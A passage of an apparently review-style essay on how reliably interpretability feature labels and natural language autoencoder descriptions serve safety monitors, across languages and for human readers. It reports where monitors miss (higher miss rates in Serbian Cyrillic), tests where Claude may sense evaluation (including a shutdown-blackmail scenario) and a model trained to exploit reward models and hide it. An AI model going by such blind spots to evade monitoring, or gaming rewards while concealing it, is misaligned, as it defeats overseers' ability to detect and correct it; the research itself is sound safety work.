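Versions with the same meaning had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If each version activates 22 features, an overlap of 0.39 means they share about 12, while 0.13 means they share about 5. Many features therefore respond to meaning across languages. The overlap was highest, at 0.57, in the lower-middle layers.

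In an earlier study of 30 sentences, *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), Karne found an overlap of 0.58 between the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a Serbian sentence and concluded that features capture meaning regardless of script. But at that overlap, two versions with 22 active features each would share only 16 of them. The other six in each version would be inactive on the same sentence in the other alphabet, and an operator might be watching one of those.

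### Counting the misses

To test individual labels, Karne used the ones that Neuronpedia publishes for four of the model's layers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written one set and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite another. Each test case was a pair of one feature and one sentence, and Karne kept a pair only if the feature was active on both the original English sentence and the reworded Russian one. A language model then removed features whose labels described spelling, formatting or a particular language, since a feature labeled "Cyrillic characters" ought to behave differently in the two scripts. For each remaining version of the sentences,

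miss rate = pairs in which the feature is silent on that version / all pairs kept

Suppose there are five pairs to begin with:

| Feature and sentence | English and Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Diseases", on an outbreak | Active on both | Active | Silent |
| "Diseases", on a vaccine | Active on both | Active | Active |
| "Airport", on a late flight | Active on both | Silent | Silent |
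| "Airport", on a new runway | Active on both | Active | Active |
| "Ceremony", on a wedding | Active on English only | Active | Silent |

The last pair does not count because the feature did not activate in Russian. Of the remaining four pairs, one is a miss in Latin script and two are misses in Cyrillic, for miss rates of 25% in Latin script and 50% in Cyrillic.

The real test had between 1,072 and 2,236 pairs at each layer. With Claude's labels, the miss rates were:

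| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for the two Serbian scripts was 30.1%, about four times the English rate and twice the Russian one. The ratio to English grew with depth, partly because the English rate fell. The gap between the scripts also grew. Cyrillic had almost the same miss rate as Latin at layer 16 but 1.35 times the Latin rate at layer 53 (plausible range 1.23 to 1.48). Even at layer 53, the features were active on about two-thirds of the Cyrillic sentences. They were active on at most a quarter of unrelated sentences.

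Karne's selection of pairs favors English over Serbian, because a feature had to respond in English to be included but did not have to respond in Serbian. If the test had started from features active in Serbian, English would probably have had more misses. The selection can't fully explain the gap, though, because the features also had to respond in Russian, and Russian still had twice the English miss rate at layer 53. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is fairer, because the features were selected using English and Russian, one language in each alphabet, and not Serbian in either script.

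The gap between English and Serbian was widest in the smallest model. With Gemini's labels, the Serbian miss rate at the deepest layer tested was 26% in the 27-billion-parameter model, 33% in the 12-billion version and 54% in the 1-billion version, where the English rate was only 6%.

The features themselves respond less reliably in Serbian, so better labels alone would not have prevented the misses. Gemini's labels gave nearly the same ratio between the scripts as Claude's, and so did a count that ignored the labels. With a more accurate label, such as "diseases and conditions, mainly in English and Russian", the operator could at least see this limitation.

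### Misses without the named thing

When a feature misses a sentence, the sentence often doesn't contain what the label names. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. In 92% of cases, the label at least partly described the texts that activated the feature most strongly, but what it named was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" was active on an English sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands but inactive on the Serbian Cyrillic version. Judged by its label, the feature gave a false alarm in English and was correctly inactive in Serbian.

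For an operator, the important figure is the miss rate among sentences that do contain the named thing. The hand check allows a rough estimate for Cyrillic at layer 53. Out of 100 pairs, about 35 are misses, and 58% of those is 20. If the named thing was present in all of the other 65 pairs, the miss rate is

20 / (20 + 65) ≈ 24%

If it was present in only 58% of those pairs too, the rate is still 35%. The true rate is probably between these two figures, but 60 cases is a small sample, and Karne judged them alone, knowing the layer and script of each. This problem does not affect the comparison between the scripts, because the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence always have the same content.

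### Weaker signals in rarer text

Karne suspects that features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most often in training. In a large public archive of web pages, about 40% to 45% are in English, 6% to 7% in Russian and less than 0.3% in Serbian. A 2016 estimate found that roughly 70% of Serbian web use was in Latin script and 30% in Cyrillic. Miss rates rise as the text gets rarer, from English to Russian to Serbian in Latin script to Serbian in Cyrillic. This is suggestive, but it comes from only four kinds of text, and Karne could not see the models' training data.

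Another possible cause is token count. Serbian takes about 2.3 tokens per word in Cyrillic and 2.0 in Latin script, compared with 1.2 for English. Karne found that differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two scripts. But Karne used the average over all layers, and the difference in misses is mainly in the deeper ones, where token count may still matter.

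The features may also be responding too weakly to count as active. An SAE sets a feature to zero unless its signal passes a threshold. At layer 31, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so a signal 40% weaker would have switched it off. Karne recorded only whether each feature was on or off at the end of each sentence, so some of the "silent" features may have been just below the threshold, or active earlier in the sentence. A monitor that checked every token might miss less.

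### Harmful requests in other languages

None of the 300 sentences was chosen for being harmful, and Karne mentions a feature labeled "deception" only as a hypothetical example. Other studies have tested signals for harmful content across languages, but they did not rely on feature names.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) found features for toxic language by counting which ones were active more often on toxic English texts than on clean ones. A few of these features detected toxic English with an F1 score above 0.90. They also worked well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Labels weren't used to choose the features, so mislabeling can't explain the drop.

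In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) studied three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages common on the web, but only 43.9% in the rarest ones. A score computed from the models' activations still separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare languages, usually with an AUROC above 0.85. However, harmful requests scored lower in those languages, so a threshold chosen for English would miss more of them. A similar drop in scores might explain Karne's misses. One or two labeled examples each of harmful and harmless requests in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold.

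A new threshold won't help if the score no longer separates harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) argue that Aziz and colleagues made the task too easy by using harmless requests that look nothing like harmful ones. Balani and Panda trained a probe on English and tested it in nine other languages, first with ordinary harmless requests and then with ones that resemble harmful requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

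| Language | AUROC, ordinary harmless requests | AUROC, lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Vietnamese | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

In Amharic the probe was close to guessing on lookalikes, and no threshold can fix that. Bad machine translation may be part of the reason, since the Amharic translations were the worst. But the Telugu and Vietnamese translations were about equally good, and the AUROC fell ten times as far in Telugu. (The paper's description of the test at one point calls the harmful requests safe, but the numbers match the published set, which has 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe lookalikes.)

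### The same name on the display

No operators took part in Karne's study, so it offers no evidence about how people would respond to a feature that works less well in Serbian, but it does show how little they would know about the feature. The Neuronpedia page for one feature of Gemma 3 27B gives a short label, the name of the model that wrote it and the note "No Scores". The example texts come from the Pile, which is mostly English. An operator who saw only the label on a dashboard would have even less information.

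Suppose the 1,000 conversations in the earlier example were in Serbian Cyrillic, and the "deception" light missed 35% of the lies it would catch in English, the same share that the features at layer 53 lost. The light would miss 8 of the 20 lies instead of 2, but the number of flags would fall only from 67 to 61. A reviewer who noticed this drop might conclude that Serbian users' conversations contained fewer lies.

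Karne suggests writing labels from examples in several languages, or marking features that respond inconsistently to equivalent sentences, but has not tested either idea. Finding suitable features again in each language may also require few labeled examples. In *Qwen-Scope*, a tenth of the labeled examples gave about 99% of the original performance.

Some companies already test such monitors in more than one language. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a classifier that uses SAE features to find personal information in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Goodfire built it with Rakuten, trained it on synthetic messages, and tested it on real ones in English and Japanese. The results focus on recall because missed cases were the main concern. But they mostly combine the two languages, so recall in Japanese could be lower than the overall score.

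## What readers do when feature names are shown or removed

The ideal experiment for measuring how a feature's name affects readers would show several groups the same evidence about the feature, give each group the correct name, a wrong name or no name, and compare their decisions. Studies of interfaces usually change more than the name. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), for example, some people designing a chatbot saw a chart that predicted its personality and others saw no chart, so any difference between the groups could come from the scores or the layout as well as the names.

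### Removing the labels from a clinical model

The experiment closest to this ideal used a language model as the reader. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) worked with models that use 48 hours of intensive-care records to predict whether a patient will die. They trained an SAE whose features each combine a few measurements over certain hours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled the features after reading the records of patients who activated them. For example, it gave the label "Progressive AKI" (acute kidney injury) to a feature based on two blood tests of kidney function.

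For each of 50 patient episodes, Claude wrote two short explanations of the model's prediction, one based on the five most important features, with their labels and descriptions, and one based on a plain list of the 75 most important individual measurements. Claude had the patient's full records for both. GPT-4o, without being told which method produced each explanation, then judged which was better at identifying clinical concepts instead of listing separate abnormalities.

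Yeo and colleagues repeated the comparison after removing the labels and descriptions. In a third version, they left these out but added a summary of how common each feature was among patients, how strongly it was linked to death, and when it usually occurred.

| What Claude received about the features | Features won | Plain list won | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and descriptions | 33 | 15 | 2 |
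| No labels or descriptions | 24 | 23 | 3 |
| No labels or descriptions, but a summary | 31 | 19 | 0 |

Without the labels and descriptions, the features' lead fell from 18 episodes to 1. The size of the fall is uncertain. If the two comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce a change that large about 8% of the time. Each name was removed along with its description of one to three sentences, so the loss of the names may not explain the whole fall. The third row suggests that labels helped partly because they contained real information about other patients.

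The judge was not a person, and the question it was given put named features at an advantage, because a writer who receives the phrase "Progressive AKI" can identify a concept by repeating it. When Yeo and colleagues let Claude group each patient's 75 measurements into its own concepts, the plain list beat the labeled features by 39 to 11. The judge apparently rewarded conceptual wording regardless of its source. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that Claude knows enough medicine to write a fluent explanation from almost any input, so a good explanation need not reflect the model's reasoning.

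Four experienced specialist doctors also compared the labeled features with the plain list. By majority vote, they preferred the features for identifying concepts in 39 episodes and the list in 4, with 7 ties. But when they judged how faithfully each explanation represented the analysis behind it, 42 of the 50 episodes were ties, so their preference for the labeled version had little to do with faithfulness. The doctors agreed with one another on individual episodes hardly more than chance would predict. They also never saw the features without labels, so their votes can't show what the labels contributed.

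### Reading the name before the evidence

A feature name gives readers a hypothesis before they look at any evidence. This can help, because a list of texts that look unrelated is easier to understand with a suggestion in mind. It can also lead to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first idea you receive.

In the *DECODE* case study, three interpretability experts looked for faulty labels among 16,384 features of Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, they could see 20 texts that activated it, descriptions by three language models, and scores for those descriptions. The study's tool grouped similar phrases from the descriptions to show where the models agreed. The experts marked each feature they inspected as "Well-Explained" or "Need Revision", then looked for the cause of each failure.

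P2 read the suggested descriptions before the texts. The suggested description for one feature was "missing". P2 searched the texts for this idea, found few matches and chose "Need Revision". When P2 looked again later, they noticed phrases such as "citation omitted", decided these expressed the same idea, and changed the verdict to "Well-Explained". P2 reversed two more verdicts in the same way.

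P1 and P3 usually formed their own idea from the texts before reading the descriptions. For one feature, P1 could find no pattern and adopted the suggestion "careful examination of records", but rejected it after rechecking the texts and finding several that didn't fit. P1 also disregarded the scores, believing they reflected how ambiguous the texts were rather than how good the descriptions were. P3 said the scores had little influence, and P2 used them only to confirm favorable verdicts.

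The researchers attribute P2's three reversals to anchoring. That is plausible, but "citation omitted" does refer to something missing, so P2's second verdict on that feature may have been correct. Reading the name first may even have caused the original rejection, by leading P2 to look for the idea in too literal a form. One person and three features are too few to tell.

P2's verdicts were at least as accurate overall as the other experts'. When the researchers compared the experts' own labels with a reference set, P2's average F1 score across the failure categories was 0.65, compared with 0.60 for P1 and 0.63 for P3. However, one of the researchers decided the reference answers after consulting a language model's reasons, with the suggested descriptions in view, so the reference set could contain some of the same anchoring.

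The danger is greatest when a reader looks for texts that fit the name and pays little attention to those that don't. Suppose a correct name fits each of the 20 texts with a probability of 90%, while a wrong but broad name fits each with a probability of 30%. The result depends heavily on how many matches satisfy the reader:

| Matches needed to accept a name | Correct name accepted | Wrong name accepted |
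|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 20 | Almost always | 96% |
| At least 15 of 20 | 99% | Almost never |

A reader who stops after finding three texts that fit a feature's name will accept nearly every name, right or wrong. P1 avoided this by noticing the texts that didn't fit.

The researchers recommend making people examine the evidence before they see a suggested name. Placing the evidence higher on the screen may not be enough, since P2 read the descriptions first even though the texts were at the top of the screen. A stricter design would hide the name until the reader had written down a guess, much as Agudo suggests that people state their own decision before seeing VioGén's. Nobody in the case study tried this. A fair test would assign the order at random and measure how often people accept names that the researchers know to be wrong.

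### Testing a name by steering

Readers may also trust a name just because it makes sense. *Clarity* (2026) found that people's trust in explanations made of named concepts closely followed a combined score for their quality, while accuracy alone predicted trust poorly. The researchers suggest that people trusted explanations that matched their intuition.

Steering gives people another basis for trust. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) asked eight machine-learning researchers and engineers to correct two faults in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Words written on a picture could override what the picture showed, and replacing a man with a woman shifted the model's guesses toward lower-status jobs. Participants first explored a tool that displayed a description, example images and an importance score for each of CLIP's SAE features. They then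 received sliders that could turn features up or down.

Seven of the eight participants scanned the descriptions and example images for suspicious features. Before steering, two expressed strong trust in the explanations because they seemed plausible. One of them called the explanation "very consistent with what I saw and with the prediction". After steering, six based their trust on how the model had responded, and the same participant described steering as a kind of verification.

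The names seem to have been the weaker part of the display. Four participants found the descriptions confusing, whereas seven valued the example images. Everyone saw both, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the names. Steering may not explain the whole change in trust either, because it always came after the exploration period, by which time participants also knew the tool better. Everyone fixed the two faults in the same order, needing an average of 2.1 attempts for the first and 1.5 for the second.

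All eight participants corrected both faults, but the faults were easy to see. Two participants fixed the first fault without identifying the feature responsible. One strengthened features related to bananas and cities until the model answered "Banana" and "Berlin". The other found a fix on the fourth attempt without having recognized the problem. A corrected answer was therefore weak evidence that the changed features had caused the fault or had accurate names. Luikham's random pushes illustrate the same problem, since they sometimes turned a language model's lies into honest answers.

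Readers need to try new inputs to test whether a feature's name is accurate. *ConceptViz* (2025), which describes a tool for exploring language-model features, gives the example of someone looking for features related to superheroes. One candidate responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to traditional heroes such as Hercules, so "entertainment franchises" would be a better name for it than "heroes". P3 asked for a similar function in *DECODE* that would let them type in a sentence and see whether the feature responded.

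Letting people change named concepts can affect how often they follow a model, but not always for the better. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested models that identify named concepts and base their answers on them. Experts who could only read the concepts agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time. Even if they agreed with every correct answer, they must have agreed with at least 11 of every 30 wrong ones. Experts who could correct the concepts agreed with the model's initial answers 66% of the time and were more accurate.

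Lay people gained less. Correcting concepts made them agree with the model more, whichever version they used, but improved their accuracy only when the model was inaccurate. The researchers suspect that unsure participants followed the model. People who change a concept themselves may trust the resulting answer more than they should.

### Labels that users could check against themselves

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, an earlier dashboard that showed users what a chatbot's activations suggested about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users were unusually well placed to check these labels because the labels described them. The researchers chose the labels in advance and fitted a linear probe to each, rather than having a language model name features from examples.

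Nineteen people, mostly with backgrounds in science or technology, asked the chatbot for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window, a version with the dashboard, and a version that also let them change the chatbot's guesses. On artificial conversations, the best probes for age, gender and education had been right 94% to 98% of the time. With real users, the guesses were right 78% of the time after six turns. Across all turns, including the early ones when the chatbot had little information, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

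Ten participants trusted the chatbot more when these guesses were correct, which was sensible because they could check the guesses themselves. But a chatbot that guesses someone's age correctly may still give unreliable travel advice, so correct guesses could also lead participants to trust things they had not checked.

Users could easily confuse two meanings of a label such as "female", which could describe the user or the chatbot's internal picture of the user. One man saw the dashboard label him female while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. Although he was not female, the label correctly described what was influencing the answers. He could check the first meaning because he knew his own gender. Users could check the second by changing the setting and seeing whether the answers changed.

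Such experiments often lowered trust because they exposed stereotypes. After one participant set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut a ten-day Maldives trip to eight days. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male felt the chatbot might be keeping information from her. In these cases, the dashboard gave people good reason to trust the chatbot less.

An operator watching a light labeled "deception" usually doesn't know whether the chatbot is lying, and so is less able to check the label than users in the TalkTuner study were. The study therefore supports giving people labels they can verify, but it offers little evidence about how people treat labels they can't. It also compared whole interfaces rather than different names for the same signal.

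### Auditing names against the evidence

Someone can check signal names before operators see them. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, did this for models that classify emotions, news topics and toxic comments. Each model based its answers on a set of unnamed signals it had learned, called concepts. Two language models then proposed names for the concepts, and a third chose between them.

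An automated auditor received each name, the phrases and examples that activated the concept most strongly, and phrases that pushed it in the opposite direction. It was not given the answer that the concept supported. It rated from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supported the name, how coherent the evidence was and how specific the name was. A name passed if it scored at least 4 for support, 4 for coherence and 3 for specificity in two of three separate audits.

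Of 300 names, 65% passed. The rate was 68% for news topics, 65% for emotions and 62% for toxic comments, where the three audits also agreed with each other least. Some of the failures could badly mislead a reader:

- "Politics" belonged to a concept whose main evidence was sports news, including "knee" and "Manchester United".
- "Oil" fitted some phrases about oil prices, but other examples were about welfare protests and an airport collapse.
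- "Rock Beats" described phrases that pushed the concept in the opposite direction from its main evidence, which included "welcome" and "congrats".
- A name that included "Negative Moral Character" belonged to a concept with several examples of people saying thank you.

An explanation usually contains several names, which makes at least one error more likely. If 62% of names are sound and the errors are independent, the chance that all the names in a five-name explanation are sound is 0.62⁵, or about 9%.

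A badly named concept can still affect the model's answer. In a separate test on the emotion task, Ranjbar and colleagues found that removing the ten concepts that most supported an answer lowered that answer's probability by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for ten random concepts. An auditor who finds a bad name should therefore correct it instead of dismissing the signal.

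Like a detection score, this kind of audit can miss cases where the named thing is present but the concept does not activate. Yeo and colleagues found another problem when they labeled the features of an ordinary SAE. Ten leading features were active for every patient, yet their labels included both "stable vital signs" and "hypotension requiring vasopressors" (low blood pressure that needs drugs to raise it). The labels seemed to describe the patients whose records Claude had read rather than what the features responded to. An audit using the same patients might well pass these labels, but one using new patients could expose the contradiction.

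Some faults appear only when an auditor compares features. In *DECODE*, P1 found one feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which activated another feature. Each description matched its own feature, so someone who checked them one at a time would have missed that the first feature skipped "state".

People can catch faults that automatic scores miss. In *DECODE*, a rule based only on the tool's measurements identified 10% of the features that had no coherent pattern, according to the reference set, and passed 58% of them as well explained. The experts identified 67% to 87%, with help from a classifier that extended their verdicts to features they hadn't inspected.

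However, people can't check every feature this way. The experts needed up to about a minute per judgement, so judging each of the 16,384 features once could take some 270 hours. The classifier was a poor substitute, since its verdicts scored only 0.23 to 0.29 against the reference set, while the experts' scored 0.60 to 0.65. A team planning to put ten features on a dashboard would do better to have several people inspect those ten directly.

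Readers also need to see audit results. A dashboard could mark a name as unsupported or show how often it fitted new examples. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) provides indirect evidence that such detail can help. Adding the size and direction of each feature's effect to charts of biased models improved people's understanding by 0.68 standard deviations and lowered their trust by 0.26. But the charts added numbers about the model rather than warnings about the names, so operators might respond differently to an "unsupported" mark beside a name that still sounds right.

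## Tools that describe a model's internal activity in sentences

A feature's name stays the same whatever the model is doing, but newer tools write a new description for each point a researcher examines. The researcher can pick one word in a conversation and read a few sentences about what the model's activations represented there. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced such a tool, which Anthropic has used to examine Claude models before releasing them.

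### From activations to text and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations at one token and writes four or five short passages about them. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the activations from that text alone.

Training has two stages. The first is needed because an unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives activations in place of a word. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer then learned to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses.

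In the second stage the verbalizer writes its own descriptions. It earns a higher reward when the reconstructor gets closer to the original activations, and the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations / average squared error of always guessing the mean)

An FVE of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always giving the average answer. The NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

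### What a good match shows

A high FVE shows that the text carries information the reconstructor can use, but not that the sentences are true, because the two models can use words in ways that differ from their ordinary meanings. If the verbalizer wrote "Paris" whenever a text was about Rome, and "Rome" whenever it was about Paris, the reconstructor would learn the swap and could rebuild the activations perfectly from descriptions that always named the wrong city. Fidelity has the same weakness when it is used to test explanations for bail decisions.

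In early experiments without the first stage, the FVE kept rising even though some descriptions became garbled. To look for hidden codes in the finished NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so little of the information was hidden in the exact wording or order. But these changes would not expose the swapped cities, because a description that named Rome would still name Rome after any of them.

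Outside researchers have shown that false descriptions can score almost as well as more truthful ones. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from Claude's ordinary guesses and the other from deliberately false ones that Claude wrote. Another Claude model then checked the descriptions' claims against the text.

| Starting guesses | Final FVE | True claims before the second stage | True claims after it |
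|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs' final scores are nearly equal, although one made true claims about ten times as often as the other. The better one's claims also became less accurate during the stage meant to improve it.

The false guesses still quoted the last words of each snippet correctly, which may be part of the explanation. An NLA that started from only the passage about those last words reached an FVE of 0.67, so a small true part may account for most of the score. Training did remove a sentence that gave the reconstructor no help because it never changed. The researchers ended every starting guess with a call for the destruction of Carthage, and it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. A false claim can survive training if it helps the reconstructor.

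These NLAs were much less accurate than Anthropic's, and the researchers used a smaller model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. The experiment therefore can't show how often descriptions of Claude's internal activity are false, but it does show that a good FVE isn't enough to determine this.

### False statements about the text

Anthropic's NLAs also produce descriptions with many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out checkable claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text Opus had been processing. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims that named a person or other entity, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations.

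Most false claims were related to the subject. The description of a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real source that did not appear in the passage. Others are harder to explain, such as a description of a rhyme about a rabbit that quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the prompt. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during the second stage of training, while the quality of the writing declined.

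The researchers advise reading descriptions for their themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and checking important findings with another method. When they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each passage, claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they had also appeared in earlier ones. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

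Even so, about a third of the claims about themes were unsupported. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same verbalizer writes every description and neighboring tokens share much of their context, so a mistake at one token can easily recur at the next.

These figures concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. An operator would care more about claims such as "the model plans to mislead the user", but there is no text to check those against. Their error rate could be higher or lower.

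### Signs that a model took a task for a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it has recognized the test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also suspect one without writing it down. One of Anthropic's tests gives Claude an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. In one run, Claude declined without mentioning a test, but the NLA's description included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

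To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and generated a description for each token. A language model then graded whether each description referred to a test or benchmark, and one that did was enough to flag the whole transcript. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

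Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this method found signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The figure was 16% in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned being tested. It was under 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude never voiced any suspicion.

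The 26% is not the share of problems that Claude believed were tests. It depends on how many tokens the researchers sampled. If each description has a probability *e* of containing a hit, and the hits are independent, then

share of transcripts flagged = 1 − (1 − *e*)⁵⁰

A result of 26% corresponds to an *e* of about 0.6%, or one description in 166. With 200 tokens per response instead of 50, the same *e* would result in flags on 70% of the transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the choice of 50 arbitrary and advise using the measure only to compare conditions.

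Some of the hits may also describe the text rather than a suspicion. One flagged description included "Consistent with swebench task format", which was true of the prompt whether or not Claude suspected anything. In a comparison group of 50 internal coding sessions, the method flagged two. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, and the descriptions apparently reflected that topic.

The researchers tested the measure in two further ways. First, they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same in all 11, though some of the differences were within the range of chance. One would expect this if the measure tracks suspicion, but also if it tracks the format of the prompt, since the rewriting changed both. Second, they steered Claude toward or away from the idea of being tested, and the rate rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations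 they tried. This is better evidence because the prompts stayed the same. However, the researchers had themselves added the idea to the activations, so the result mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect it there.

The method can also miss suspicions that the model states in writing. In the blackmail test, Claude openly wrote that it might be in a test in more transcripts than the method flagged. A sample of fifty tokens from a response of several thousand will often miss the relevant passage, but even descriptions of tokens right beside the written suspicion did not mention it. If the descriptions show no sign of test awareness, that is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

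### Changing behavior by editing a description

If a description captures something the model uses, it should be possible to change the model's behavior by changing the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 tended to end the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activity at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit.

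The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "carrots" with "cheese" and "habit" with "house". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two results, Δ. They then pushed Claude's activations *h* at that token in the direction of Δ:

new activations = *h* + α × |*h*| × Δ / |Δ|

Here α sets the strength of the steering. When α was large enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

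Because the edit contained the word "mouse", it may simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but its instructions indicated a reward for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered Claude with the difference between the two versions. Claude gave odd numbers much more often, and the effect was larger than when they steered it in a random direction.

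This is good but fragile evidence that the edited theme affected the answer. Small changes to the prompt altered how often Claude chose even numbers in the first place, and the researchers could not reproduce the behavior through the public version of the model. A successful edit also doesn't support the rest of a description. For example, the description about the rabbit also contained the made-up white jacket.

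### Finding a hidden motive

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs help with an audit, an investigation into why a model behaves as it does. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive and dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. It was first trained on made-up documents which said that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, favor such habits. It then learned to exploit these preferences and hide that it was doing so. An automated auditor succeeded if it discovered this motive behind the habits.

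Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. This is a large relative improvement, but auditors with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time.

Several details of the setup probably helped. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned from the made-up documents. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought an earlier version had undervalued. They read activations from a layer just before the middle of the network; an NLA for a later layer mentioned some of the odd habits but not the motive behind them. An NLA also raised the win rate of auditors who could search all of the training data, but it didn't help those who could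 search only the data from the first stage of training, where a simple search often found the made-up documents almost immediately.

### Predicting what a model will do

An explanation of why a model did something should help predict what it would do in slightly different circumstances. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested NLAs and other tools on this. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on the original NLA research, so they had no obvious reason to want NLAs to do badly.

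The researchers began by finding odd behavior in ordinary conversations. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. They collected 1,294 such edits to Gemma's prompts, some of which changed its behavior a lot and others hardly at all.

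Another model then read each transcript and estimated the probability that the edit would matter. It did this with the transcript alone, with added labels of SAE features, or with added NLA descriptions. The table shows the AUROC for each, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With SAE labels | With NLA descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.812 |
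| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.808 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.746 | 0.654 |

Neither tool helped any of the predictors, and both made Gemini's predictions worse. A third tool, which answers questions about activations, did not help either. Allowing more queries or showing more tokens made no difference.

The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behavior in question, but they almost never connected the two. Among 479 edits that changed Gemma's behavior, the descriptions stated the cause for only three (0.6%). The predictor could already see most of the other clues in the transcript.

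The descriptions also tended to persuade Claude that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. These changes would roughly cancel out in an overall score.

In one case, a user asked Gemma what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from an unrelated default setting in the prompt. The descriptions at that point repeatedly referred to famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity, and lowered its estimate of the chance that changing the default would matter, from 56% to 32%. But changing the default stopped Gemma from looking up "xqc".

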